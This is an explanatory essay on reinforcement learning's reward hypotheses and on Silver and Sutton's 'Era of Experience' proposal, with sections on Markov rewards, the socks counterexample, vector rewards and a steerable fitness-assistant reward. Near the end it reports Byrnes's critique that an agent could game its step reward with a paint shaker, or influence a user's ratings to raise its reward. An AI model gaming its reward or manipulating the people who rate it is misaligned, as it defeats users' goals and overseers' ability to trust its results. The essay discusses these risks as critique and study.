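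Roitblat draws a related objection from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The arches of St Mark's in Venice leave roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels, which artists decorated, but nobody built the arches to create those spaces. Some abilities may likewise be by-products of others. A talent for composing fugues, for example, might come from hearing, memory and pattern recognition without ever having brought its owner any reward. This would be a problem for the claim that all of intelligence serves reward, but a much smaller one for the claim that most of it does.

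The demand claim would be more useful if it predicted which abilities a high-scoring agent will have, given an environment and a reward specified in advance. The environment has to be specified because an agent can earn nearly all the available reward and still lack an ability that its experience did not require. For example, the superhuman Go program KataGo did not learn to handle certain ring-shaped groups, which were rare in its training games, and opponents later used them to beat it.

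Despite these weaknesses, the idea is a practical guide to research. A laboratory that accepts it will spend less effort on separate modules for vision, language and planning, and more on rich environments and learning algorithms. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) similarly judges that defining intelligence as the ability to maximize rewards is simple and fruitful in reinforcement learning, but that rewards are hard to define precisely in practice.

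### Would an agent learn these abilities?

The learning claim matters most to anyone who wants to build AGI, and Silver and colleagues present it as a conjecture. They offer no "theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of learning agents (how much experience an agent needs), and they accept that people can construct environments in which learning fails.

Roitblat told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough with unlimited time, but that otherwise it resembles monkeys typing at random until they produce a given text. How long it takes depends heavily on the reward. On a keyboard with 27 keys, there are 27^20, or about 4 × 10^28, possible strings of 20 characters. If a learner is rewarded only when the whole phrase is right, it will need far longer than the age of the universe to find it at a million tries a second. If it instead learns after each keystroke whether that character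 was right, it needs on average 27 random tries per character, or 540 in all.

Rewards are sparse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points come after a long series of correct moves, while some other Atari games award points every few seconds. Silver and colleagues say that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. They respond to the worry that reward carries too little information by arguing that an agent can learn from much more than reward. A value function turns a distant reward into a series of nearer predictions. An agent can also train a world model on every observation, including those without reward, and learn by watching what others do.

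That is a good answer to the comparison with monkeys, but it changes what "enough" means. Reward still defines the goal, but most of what the agent learns may come from predicting its observations or copying others. An agent that develops among people could learn much from them and still count as maximizing reward. The hypothesis therefore does not imply that an agent should do without human knowledge, although AlphaGo Zero had made that approach attractive.

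"Reward is enough" argues that human examples are not enough. Its example is that a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of data may generalize a little beyond it, but it cannot try something new, see what happens and correct itself. This argument supports some interaction with the world, but it doesn't establish how much an agent needs, or how much less it would need if it started from human data.

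"Reward is enough" cites AlphaZero, the Atari agents, and robots rewarded for each successful grip as evidence that reward-driven learning works. The robots also learned to separate an object from a pile and to adjust a bad grasp, without separate rewards for either skill. The paper describes all these examples as "far narrower in scope" than the environments that animals and people face. The game results also relied on simulators that could supply nearly unlimited practice. These examples make the learning claim more plausible, but they do not show whether an agent could feasibly get the amount of experience it would need in a richer world.

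### What evolution and the programmers supplied

People do not start from nothing, so human intelligence is weaker evidence for the claim than it might seem, even though the natural world did produce it. Roitblat's main objection in *Building artificial intelligence* is that reward selects among alternatives and cannot create them. In evolution, mutation and recombination create new variants, and natural selection then keeps some of them. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be, because its body and brain, which took a very long time to evolve, limit what it can learn.

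Something similar happened in the mid-twentieth century, when B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists used food to train pigeons to peck at an illuminated disc. Researchers took this as a general demonstration of what reward can do. Much later, they found that pigeons tend to peck at a lit disc in a dark box even without a reward, so the experimenters had happened to choose a task that suited the animal.

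Roitblat thinks AlphaZero benefited from help of this kind. Its designers said it learned without human knowledge of the particular game, but they gave it the rules, a network that took board positions as input, and a search procedure suited to games with alternating turns. It never had to discover that it was playing a game or that it could not stack the stones in a pile. Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn Monopoly.

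Roitblat's point about built-in structure is sound, but he overstates it when he says that reinforcement learning can only select actions that already exist. The individual actions must exist, but an agent can combine them in ways that nobody supplied, just as a writer can produce a novel with a few dozen keys. AlphaGo's move 37 was an ordinary legal move, yet it surprised professional players. There are far too many combinations to try them all, however, so the agent needs some way of preferring promising ones. MuZero, which searched without being given the rules, weakened Roitblat's example further, though its model couldn't represent the dice in Monopoly.

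Silver and colleagues accept that some environments demand innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Evolution provides this knowledge in animals, and designers provide it in artificial agents. The paper adds that an agent's capacity limits how much knowledge it can start with, and that designers find useful knowledge hard to build in. A person might be born in the Arctic and face polar bears, or in Africa and face lions, so most detailed knowledge has to come from experience.

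"Reward is enough" also applies its hypothesis to evolution. Reproductive success can be seen as a reward that natural selection maximizes over generations. On this view, evolution produces a baby's brain, which then develops into an adult's by learning from internal rewards such as pleasure and pain.

This makes the theory more complete but weakens human intelligence as evidence for the learning claim. The human mind is the product of billions of years of selection across enormous populations, followed by a lifetime of learning. An artificial agent that starts with random weights would have to make up for all that earlier selection. Its designers could run a vast search of their own, build in more structure, or begin with a network that has learned from human text. The slogan doesn't specify which of these is best or how many resources it would take.

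### A goal that a simple reward cannot express

So far, the reward has been something fairly easy to count, such as nuts or pebbles. But people want a general-purpose agent to do whatever they ask, and that is difficult if Sutton's reward hypothesis is false and some goals cannot be turned into a reward.

Abel and colleagues tested the reward hypothesis with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximizes reward. Alice can use only a Markov reward, which may depend on the current state, the action taken and the next state, but not on anything earlier. They proved that she cannot express some tasks this way, even in an environment with two states and two actions.

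For an everyday version, suppose Bob is dressing in the dark. He puts a sock on his left foot and then one on his right, choosing black or white each time. Alice doesn't mind which colour he wears as long as the socks match. The states are "left foot next" and "right foot next", and the acceptable policies are the two that take the same action in both states. Can Alice set rewards that make the two matching pairs best and the two mixed pairs worse?

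Suppose she gives Bob a reward of 1 for each black sock he wears and 0 for each white one. He gets 2 for two black socks and 0 for two white socks, so she has ruled out an acceptable choice. If she also gives him 1 for each white sock, he gets 2 for every combination and has no reason to wear a matching pair.

No other numbers will work. Write L for the reward on the left foot and R for the reward on the right, with b and w for the colours. The two matching pairs together earn

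$$(L_b + R_b) + (L_w + R_w)$$

and the two mixed pairs together earn

$$(L_b + R_w) + (L_w + R_b).$$

These are the same four numbers, so the totals are equal. If both matching pairs earn the highest possible amount, M, the mixed pairs must also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M and is just as good as a matching pair. Discounting makes no difference, because it reduces both right-foot rewards by the same factor.

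Abel and colleagues use an example in which the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns it into the sock problem. They also give a more natural case, in which a robot on a grid may go in any direction but must keep to the same one. A reward that depends only on the robot's position and current move can't express this requirement.

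A looser standard, which requires only that every good combination score higher than every bad one, sometimes works for Alice. If she accepts everything except two white socks, no reward makes the three good combinations equal and the bad one worse, but a reward of 1 per black sock gives the good ones 2, 1 and 1 and the bad one 0. The looser standard doesn't help with matching socks, because the two matching pairs have the same total reward as the two mismatched pairs and so can't both score higher than both of them.

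To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and the proportion it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random, these proportions are little guide to the goals people actually have, but they do show that the counterexample isn't an isolated case.

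The same researchers found an efficient way to construct a reward whenever one exists. Their algorithm looks for a reward under which each acceptable policy earns more than the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single action. It solves all these conditions together and reports if there is no solution. The McGill lecturer cites this work as evidence that finding the right reward can be surprisingly easy. But the algorithm needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and a designer who had both would have little need for an agent that discovers good behaviour. A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another, and sometimes no single reward expresses the task in both.

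### When the reward hypothesis holds

The sock problem disappears if Bob can remember the first sock. There are then three situations instead of two, because "right foot next" splits according to the colour on the left foot. Alice can give a reward of 1 when the second sock matches, which expresses her goal as an ordinary Markov reward. So the counterexample shows a limit of rewards without memory, not of rewards that are a single number.

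Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are complete records of what the agent saw and did, and over gambles between histories. One policy is better than another if it eventually leads to histories that the designer prefers. Under this interpretation, they proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

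1. Completeness: the firm can compare any two histories. It may be indifferent between them, but it can't have no answer.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers a fast trip to a slow one, and a slow trip to a collision, it prefers the fast trip to the collision.
3. Independence: if it prefers a fast trip to a slow one, it also prefers a half chance of the fast trip to a half chance of the slow one, provided that the other half is the same in both gambles.
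4. Continuity: there is a break-even gamble. At some probability of a collision, perhaps a tiny one, the firm is indifferent between a certain slow trip and a gamble that otherwise gives a fast trip.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the beginning of two histories may weaken the firm's preference between them, by a factor γ from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step, but it can't reverse the preference.

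The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. If they hold, every history can be given a single score such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. The reward at each step can then be the change in that score. But computing this reward may require the whole history, which a limited agent or designer may be unable to store.

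The fifth condition removes this need for memory, and it is the one the sock goal violates. Alice prefers a right sock that matches the left one, so changing the left sock from black to white reverses her preference about the right sock. The condition only allows the left sock to weaken that preference.

The discount factor in this theorem can vary between steps, so the theorem covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue indefinitely. It does not guarantee that every rational goal can be expressed with one fixed discount, such as MuZero's 0.997.

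Whether the reward hypothesis is true therefore depends on whether people's goals satisfy the conditions, and some apparently do not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness, using the example of happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider impossible to compare. It also questions independence. In a set of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people give up some expected money for a guaranteed prize, but stop doing so once both options are uncertain. Maximizing the expected value of a single score cannot reproduce that pattern.

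Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour may differ from their goals, so someone who chooses inconsistently may be making a mistake. That is often plausible, but it assumes that the underlying goal is consistent, which is part of what the critics dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, do not want to abandon reward. They recommend that researchers learn what each condition excludes and stay open to other ways of stating goals.

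### One reward or several?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and his co-authors in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that maximizing reward may explain intelligence but reject that the reward can be a scalar, or single number. They would give the agent a vector, a list with a separate number for each objective. A taxi might receive one number each for speed, safety and energy use.

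Silver and his co-authors wrote that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums rule out some sensible compromises. For example, suppose a taxi has three driving styles. The fast style scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the gentle style scores 0 and 10, and the balanced style scores 4 and 4. If the firm gives speed a weight of w and comfort a weight of 1 − w, the fast style earns 10w and the gentle style earns 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, while the balanced style always earns 4, so a firm that maximizes a weighted sum will never choose it. But a passenger who judges a trip by its worse score would prefer the balanced style, because its worse score is 4 and the other two styles' is 0.

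This limit applies to weighted sums, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The firm could set the taxi's reward at the end of each trip to the worse of its two scores. The balanced style would then get 4 and the others would get 0. As with the socks, the agent may need more memory, because it has to track both scores during the trip.

This solution also fails for some goals. Vamplew and colleagues mention lexicographic goals, which rank objectives in strict order of priority. The firm might compare safety first and consider speed only when two options are equally safe. It would then reject even a one-in-a-billion extra chance of a collision to save an hour, so it has no break-even gamble and its preferences violate continuity.

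Bowling and colleagues give the best reply to the case for several rewards. They accept that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but point out that the extra goals always violate at least one of the five conditions, so anyone who uses them should be willing to defend the violation. That is hard to do for goals that put safety strictly first. Every taxi trip carries some risk of a collision, so a firm with such a goal would never send a taxi out if it could leave it in the garage.

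The reply is less convincing for constraints. Suppose the firm wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel a day on average, and it is considering three plans.

| Plan | Daily earnings | Fuel in litres |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 12 |
| C | 20 | 4 |

Plan B breaks the limit, so the firm prefers A to B. Suppose it instead tosses a coin each morning and follows plan C on heads. On average, following A on tails earns it 35 and uses 7 litres a day, while following B on tails earns it 50 and uses 8. Both options are within the limit, so the firm now prefers using B on tails. Adding the same half chance of C to each side has reversed its preference, which violates independence.

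Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form to show that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. But a firm could ordinarily want to limit its average fuel use. If the theory excludes that goal, this seems at least as good a reason to doubt that the theory covers all goals as to doubt that the firm is rational. In practice, the firm might get close by including a penalty for fuel use in the reward, but they note that such a combined reward does not solve these problems in general.

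Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution may maximize reproductive success, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, safety and company. Because pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours, they conclude that the two could not be combined in one signal. That doesn't follow, since a single reward could fall sharply with pain and slowly with hunger, and the animal would attend to the pain first. The biology does suggest that several signals are useful to animals, which is a reason to consider them in machines.

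Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even some use of language. They doubt that it could produce the most sophisticated conversation, in which a speaker tries to persuade somebody without losing their trust. But the conflict between these two aims does not by itself require two rewards, because an agent that maximizes long-term return has a reason to preserve the trust of someone whose cooperation it will need later.

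Their practical argument is stronger. Suppose the taxi firm decides that comfort now matters more than speed. An agent that has only received a combined score can't tell how much of it came from speed and how much from comfort, so it may have to learn again, whereas an agent that has kept the scores separate can prepare policies for different priorities and switch almost at once. In a shorter paper, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) consider the possibility that an agent with a scalar reward might work out such distinctions from its observations, but they think building in separate objectives is more practical. They also expect designers to find several simple rewards easier to specify than one that captures everything. They consider a single reward dangerous too, but that is a separate question from whether it is enough for intelligence.

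A system with separate rewards still has to trade one objective against another. A taxi approaching an amber light must either brake or drive on, so something in the system has to determine whether the time saved is worth the risk. With a scalar reward, the designer makes that choice before training, but with a vector of rewards, people can make it later and revise it after seeing how the taxi drives.

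## What is the 2025 case for agents that learn from their own experience?

"Reward is enough" left two practical questions open: where an agent would get enough experience, and how people would direct an agent that pursues a reward. In April 2025, two of its four authors returned to these questions in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems.

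The paper is a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. Silver was then Google DeepMind's vice president of reinforcement learning, and the company helped to spread his argument. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) lists a Google DeepMind web address for the PDF, and the company's podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025) discusses the same ideas. But only Silver and Sutton signed the chapter, and the publicity doesn't show that Google DeepMind adopted their argument.

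### Is human data running out?

Large language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using examples and judgments from experts. Silver and Sutton accept that this has produced very general systems. They doubt that it can take AI far beyond human ability, partly because the useful data is running out and partly because a model can't learn what nobody has discovered yet by imitating people.

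Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but they moved the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages make good training data and that training on the same text several times does little harm. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes the supply as already exhausted, which goes further than this estimate.

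Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue after the text runs out. Developers could, for example, train larger models on the same data. Before the gains level off, this might improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would.

Silver and Sutton make a narrower claim, about data that could still improve a strong agent in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists mathematical text and high-quality code among the kinds in short supply, and notes that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. The premise is therefore well supported, though it is uncertain when such data will run out. Silver and Sutton also write that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement. That claim is hard to test because developers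 were already combining supervised learning with other methods.

### Why imitation might not be enough

Silver and Sutton argue that the most valuable new knowledge, such as the proof of an unproved theorem, is missing from human data because nobody has discovered it yet. They imagine agents that had learned to reason from the texts of earlier periods. A thousand years ago, such an agent might have explained a physical problem in terms of God, and 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. To get beyond those ideas, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and look at the results.

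Some discoveries need much less contact with the world than others. A new theorem follows from known axioms, so an agent can look for it by thinking and check the proof with software, but it can't use those methods to find out whether a drug works. Sutton draws a similar distinction in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, where he says that mathematics is closer to computation but that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

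Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This supports the claim that an agent can produce its own useful data in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that agents can do so in medicine or materials science, where every check may take weeks.

Silver and Sutton also want the data to get better as the agent does. AlphaZero's self-play had this property, because each improvement in the network produced stronger games to learn from. They argue that a fixed method of generating synthetic data would "quickly become outstripped".

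*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) gives some reason to think that a fixed supply of text can improve models for longer than rereading alone suggests. In its experiment, two models of the same size trained on 10 billion tokens of original text. One went through the text four times. The other went through it once with generated reasoning added, so both processed 40 billion tokens. The first model's scores levelled off or rose slowly, while the second's kept rising, especially in mathematics. But these were small models trained on little data, and the experiment didn't test whether added reasoning would keep helping an agent that was already better than its source.

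### The bitter lesson

The argument builds on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually perform best by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs because it helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that improve with more of it overtake the hand-built ones. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

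Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 used massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed a similar pattern some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and neural networks then relied on such knowledge even less. Computer vision researchers similarly gave up hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

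The 2019 essay supports the 2025 argument less than the shared slogan suggests. Sutton counts modern speech recognition, which he writes learns from "huge training sets", as a victory for general methods. He objected to building in researchers' theories about speech, not to learning from human speech. By that standard, a language model trained on most of the internet could count as a success for the bitter lesson. Also, none of his four cases involves an agent that learned from its own experience in the physical world. Chess and Go can be simulated exactly, and the speech and vision systems learned from existing recordings and pictures.

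Sutton told Patel it was an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also contain a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Patel suggested combining the two. A language model already gets some answers right, so reinforcement learning has some successes to build on, which DQN lacked in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge isn't necessarily bad in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. AlphaProof is a difficult case for his view because it started with human proofs. Sutton also said that the bitter lesson was an observation about one period of history and might not apply to the next 70 years.

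Silver and Sutton are more accommodating of human data and language models in the 2025 paper than Sutton was in the interview. They write that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", because people are part of an agent's environment. They also allow a planning agent to use a language model's computations to choose its actions.

### Simulation, human data, experience

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning agents mastered games and other tasks with a simulator and a clear reward. The era of human data brought language models. In the era of experience, they expect agents to combine the generality of language models with AlphaZero's ability to make its own discoveries.

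Silver and Sutton illustrate this with a curve showing the share of the field's effort and computation that goes into reinforcement learning. The curve peaks around AlphaZero, dips, and rises again with AlphaProof, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. They call the figure a sketch, so it shows their view of the history rather than measured data.

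Silver and Sutton argue that earlier systems did not leave the simulator because simulations offered closed problems with one exact reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many goals that are hard to define. If somebody asks for help with a difficult letter, for example, the agent has no score to measure how well it did. Silver and Sutton's list of successes includes cooling a data centre, which is a physical process with an obvious quantity to reduce. This suggests that finding a reward was at least as much of an obstacle as leaving the simulator.

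A model trained on human data can learn to write a letter from thousands of examples, without a reward function. When developers did use reinforcement learning on language models, they usually based the reward on people's judgments of the answers. These judgments reduced the need for value functions, and the models needed less exploration because they already gave sensible answers. Silver and Sutton think the field lost the agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself in the process. To recover it, they propose that agents learn from one long stream of experience, act in the world, get their rewards from measured consequences, and plan or reason in ways that don't depend on human language.

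### A lifetime of learning

Silver and Sutton write that a language model usually carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next, whereas the agents they describe would keep learning for years. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise over many months, and a science agent might spend years looking for a new material. Such an agent could accept a short-term loss for a benefit much later. It wouldn't necessarily have to keep retraining its network, because Silver and Sutton also count adapting to information in the model's context as learning.

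The longer an agent runs, the harder it is to work out which action caused which result. If a health assistant acted once an hour with the discount that MuZero used in Atari, it would look only about two weeks ahead. To look a year ahead, it would need a horizon of 8,760 steps, which means a discount of about 0.9999 per step.

Sutton told Patel that a value function lets an agent learn before a distant reward arrives. In his example, the founder of a company may wait ten years for the payoff, but every sign of progress raises the estimated chance of success, and that increase can reinforce the actions that led to it.

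In the interview, Sutton also said agents need to keep learning because the world is so large that no training set could include everything about a particular company, client or home. But he admitted that current networks are bad at this kind of learning. Training on something new often damages what they already know, and he said the field has very few automatic methods for making a lesson from one situation carry over well to another. These weaknesses are hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's claim that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation.

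Research described as learning from experience often still uses short episodes. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model had to solve the puzzles Frozen Lake and Sokoban without being given the rules, and received a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end of each attempt. The model did learn from experience, but its separate attempts were much closer to playing an Atari game than to a lifelong stream of experience.

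### Acting and measuring the result

The second change lets agents do more than write text for people. An agent might use a computer through its screen and keyboard, like a person, or run code and call other programs directly. It might also point a telescope or control a laboratory's robotic arm. Silver and Sutton cited prototypes that already operated computers in this way, so their premise that agents can act in the digital world described existing systems as well as predicting future ones.

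The third change Silver and Sutton want is grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions. This is possible because an agent that acts can observe what happens next. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, an expert who calls a cake recipe good after reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, even though that is also a human opinion.

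The difference matters when the expert is wrong. If AlphaGo's reward had come from the professional commentators who at first thought move 37 was a mistake, AlphaGo would have learned not to play it. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually caps an agent's performance in this way.

They also claim that there will be "no shortage" of signals to serve as grounded rewards, and list profit, exam results, energy consumption and many others. The world has plenty of measurements, but it is less clear that enough of them are good measures of what people want. One of their examples is a science agent that tries to reduce global warming and is rewarded based on carbon dioxide levels. The signal is real, but a single agent would change it so little and so slowly that the agent could hardly learn anything from it.

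Later work on agents describes the same difficulty. *Echo* (2026) points out that an agent in an open-ended digital workspace collects a lot of experience but cannot automatically tell whether an action achieved what the user wanted. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) cites Silver and Sutton's vision but works around the lack of reliable rewards. Its agents try their own actions and learn from the situations that follow, without anyone scoring the results. So experience can be useful before there is a good reward, but the agent's goal must then come from somewhere else.

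### Thinking in other languages

Language models often improve their answers by writing out intermediate steps first. Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for these steps. An agent that learned how to think from experience might find a more efficient one, such as lists of numbers that don't correspond to words. MuZero's hidden states are a small example of such a medium.

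They also propose connecting thinking to the outside world through a world model. Before a health assistant recommends a gym or a health podcast, it could predict how each suggestion would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and how the user might reply. It would then choose the better suggestion and correct its model when the prediction turned out wrong.

Patel thinks a language model already has a world model, since it could hardly predict so much text without one. Sutton replied that it has learned to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. When Patel pointed out that one can ask such a model how a user will respond, Sutton answered that the model would give a prediction but would not learn from being wrong. His objection is mainly to how the models learn, since a language model could contain a good deal of knowledge about the world and still fail to update it after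 a surprise.

### A reward the user can steer

People want an assistant that can help with different goals at different times, such as improving their fitness or learning Spanish. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent with a single fixed reward signal doesn't seem to meet this need, and they sketch one possible solution.

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network, the reward network, takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, including measured signals. It outputs a single number, the reward.
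3. The agent learns by trial and error to get as much of this reward as it can.
4. The user says how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the reward network so that it picks or combines the signals better. The agent then learns from the new reward.

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, because one learning process runs inside another. They give no equations, but it can be written like this:

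$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\phi(x_t)\right], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\ F(\pi_\phi)$$

R is the reward network, φ are its adjustable weights, and x_t is the record of interactions and signals up to step t. In the left-hand equation, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return. In the right-hand equation, F is the user's satisfaction with the results of that policy, and training adjusts the reward network to maximize F.

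In the paper's fitness example, the reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The paper gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the user starts with a resting heart rate of 70 beats per minute, seven hours of sleep and 6,000 steps a day. The network gives one point for each beat below 70, each extra 15 minutes of sleep and each extra 1,000 steps, and subtracts points for opposite changes. It then multiplies each kind of point by a weight and adds up the results.

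At first the weights are 0.2 for heart rate, 0.2 for sleep and 0.6 for steps. The agent can suggest late runs, morning walks or early nights, and we assume for simplicity that it can predict their effects accurately.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward at first | After first feedback | After second feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late runs | 66 | 6 h | 14,000 | **4.8** | 0.0 | 1.6 |
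| Morning walks | 67 | 7 h 15 min | 10,000 | 3.2 | 2.0 | **2.4** |
| Early nights | 69 | 8 h | 6,000 | 1.0 | **2.6** | 2.0 |

Late runs earn 4 points for heart rate, lose 4 for sleep and earn 8 for steps. Their reward is 0.2 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, the highest of the three options, so the agent recommends late runs. After four weeks the user rates the result 3 out of 10 and complains of being tired.

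The first round of feedback changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Late runs now earn no reward, because the lost sleep cancels the other gains, and the agent switches to early nights. Four weeks later the user feels rested but no fitter, and gives a rating of 6. The second round changes the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and morning walks now earn the highest reward.

The user gave two ratings and two short comments, and never had to judge a plan in advance. The tracker supplied 168 readings, three a day for eight weeks. This illustrates Silver and Sutton's claim that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous learning.

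The example makes the hardest step, interpreting the user's feedback, look easy. A rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't indicate which weight was wrong, so the network also had to interpret the complaint about tiredness correctly. It might instead have concluded that the user disliked running or had a cold. Silver and Sutton don't specify how the network would learn to distinguish these explanations. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, also reads the proposal as a way to weight a list of signals, and objects that an agent could earn reward for steps by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

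### What changed since 2021

"Reward is enough" was about what abilities a reward would produce, so the choice of reward didn't matter much. By 2025, Silver and Sutton were also asking whether the agent would do what its user wanted, which depends heavily on the choice of reward. They still mention the idea that one signal might be enough for broad intelligence, but say only that "there is an argument" for it.

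The summary of the older hypothesis has also changed. According to a footnote in the 2025 paper, intelligence "can emerge naturally" from maximizing rewards, which may include human feedback. "Can emerge naturally" sounds more like a claim about what agents would learn in practice than the 2021 wording did.

The new design partly answers Vamplew and colleagues' argument for using several rewards. Heart rate, sleep and steps remain separate measurements, so people can change the balance between them after seeing the results. The agent still receives a single number, but the network needn't compute it as a weighted sum. It could, for example, give no reward when someone sleeps less than six hours.

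The system may still have a single, fixed overall goal. Silver and Sutton suggest that one can view the user's feedback as the overall reward, and the changing mixture of signals as a means of increasing it. Byrnes doubts that this is exactly equivalent to using the mixture as the reward. In the fitness example, the agent earns reward for sleep and steps, and the user's rating only changes how much each counts. If the rating were the agent's reward, the agent would have a direct reason to influence what the user says.

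### Can experience replace simulation?

The paper mixes observations about 2025 with forecasts, often within a paragraph. The limited stock of human text, AlphaZero's discoveries and the first agents that could operate a computer were facts. The paper forecasts that experience will outgrow human data, that grounded signals will measure people's goals well enough, and that user feedback will correct the reward when they don't. Silver and Sutton hedge some of these forecasts with "likely" and "may", but by November 2025 Silver (2025) described the transition as "inevitable" in the abstract of a talk called *The Era of Experience*.

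Physicists who discussed the idea with Silver in September 2025 were less sure that it would suit their field. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports an example from Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works at the Large Hadron Collider. An agent might learn to control the magnets that keep the protons on course, but a single error could melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer added that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and practically free, whereas every experiment on a physical system takes time and money. Silver agreed that the method suits situations where mistakes are small and an agent can learn from them to avoid big ones.

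The fitness assistant shows that experience can be slow to gather even when mistakes do little harm. If each plan takes four weeks to test, one user can provide 13 trials a year. At that rate, the assistant would need over three million years to match the 44 million chess games that AlphaZero played in nine hours.

Sharing what its copies learn would help the assistant a great deal. Sutton told Patel that digital agents could do this, while every child has to start again. A million users would provide 44 million trials in less than three and a half years, but bodies and goals differ, so one person's results would be only a rough guide to another's. The assistant could also learn more from each trial by using a world model. Or it could begin with what people have already written about sleep and exercise, and so need far fewer trials. Patel defended that starting point, but Sutton distrusts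 it.

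## How far has learning from experience replaced learning from human data?

Systems built since 2024 provide some evidence on how much an agent needs to start from human knowledge. The claim that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the human data it started from holds up fairly well where a computer can check the answers. Evidence for the stronger claim that experience is now the main source of improvement comes mostly from mathematics and games. The strongest claim, that developers can do without human data altogether, has little support outside games.

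### Proofs that a computer can check

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, comes closest to repeating AlphaZero's success outside board games. It works in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues turned Lean into something like a one-player game (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

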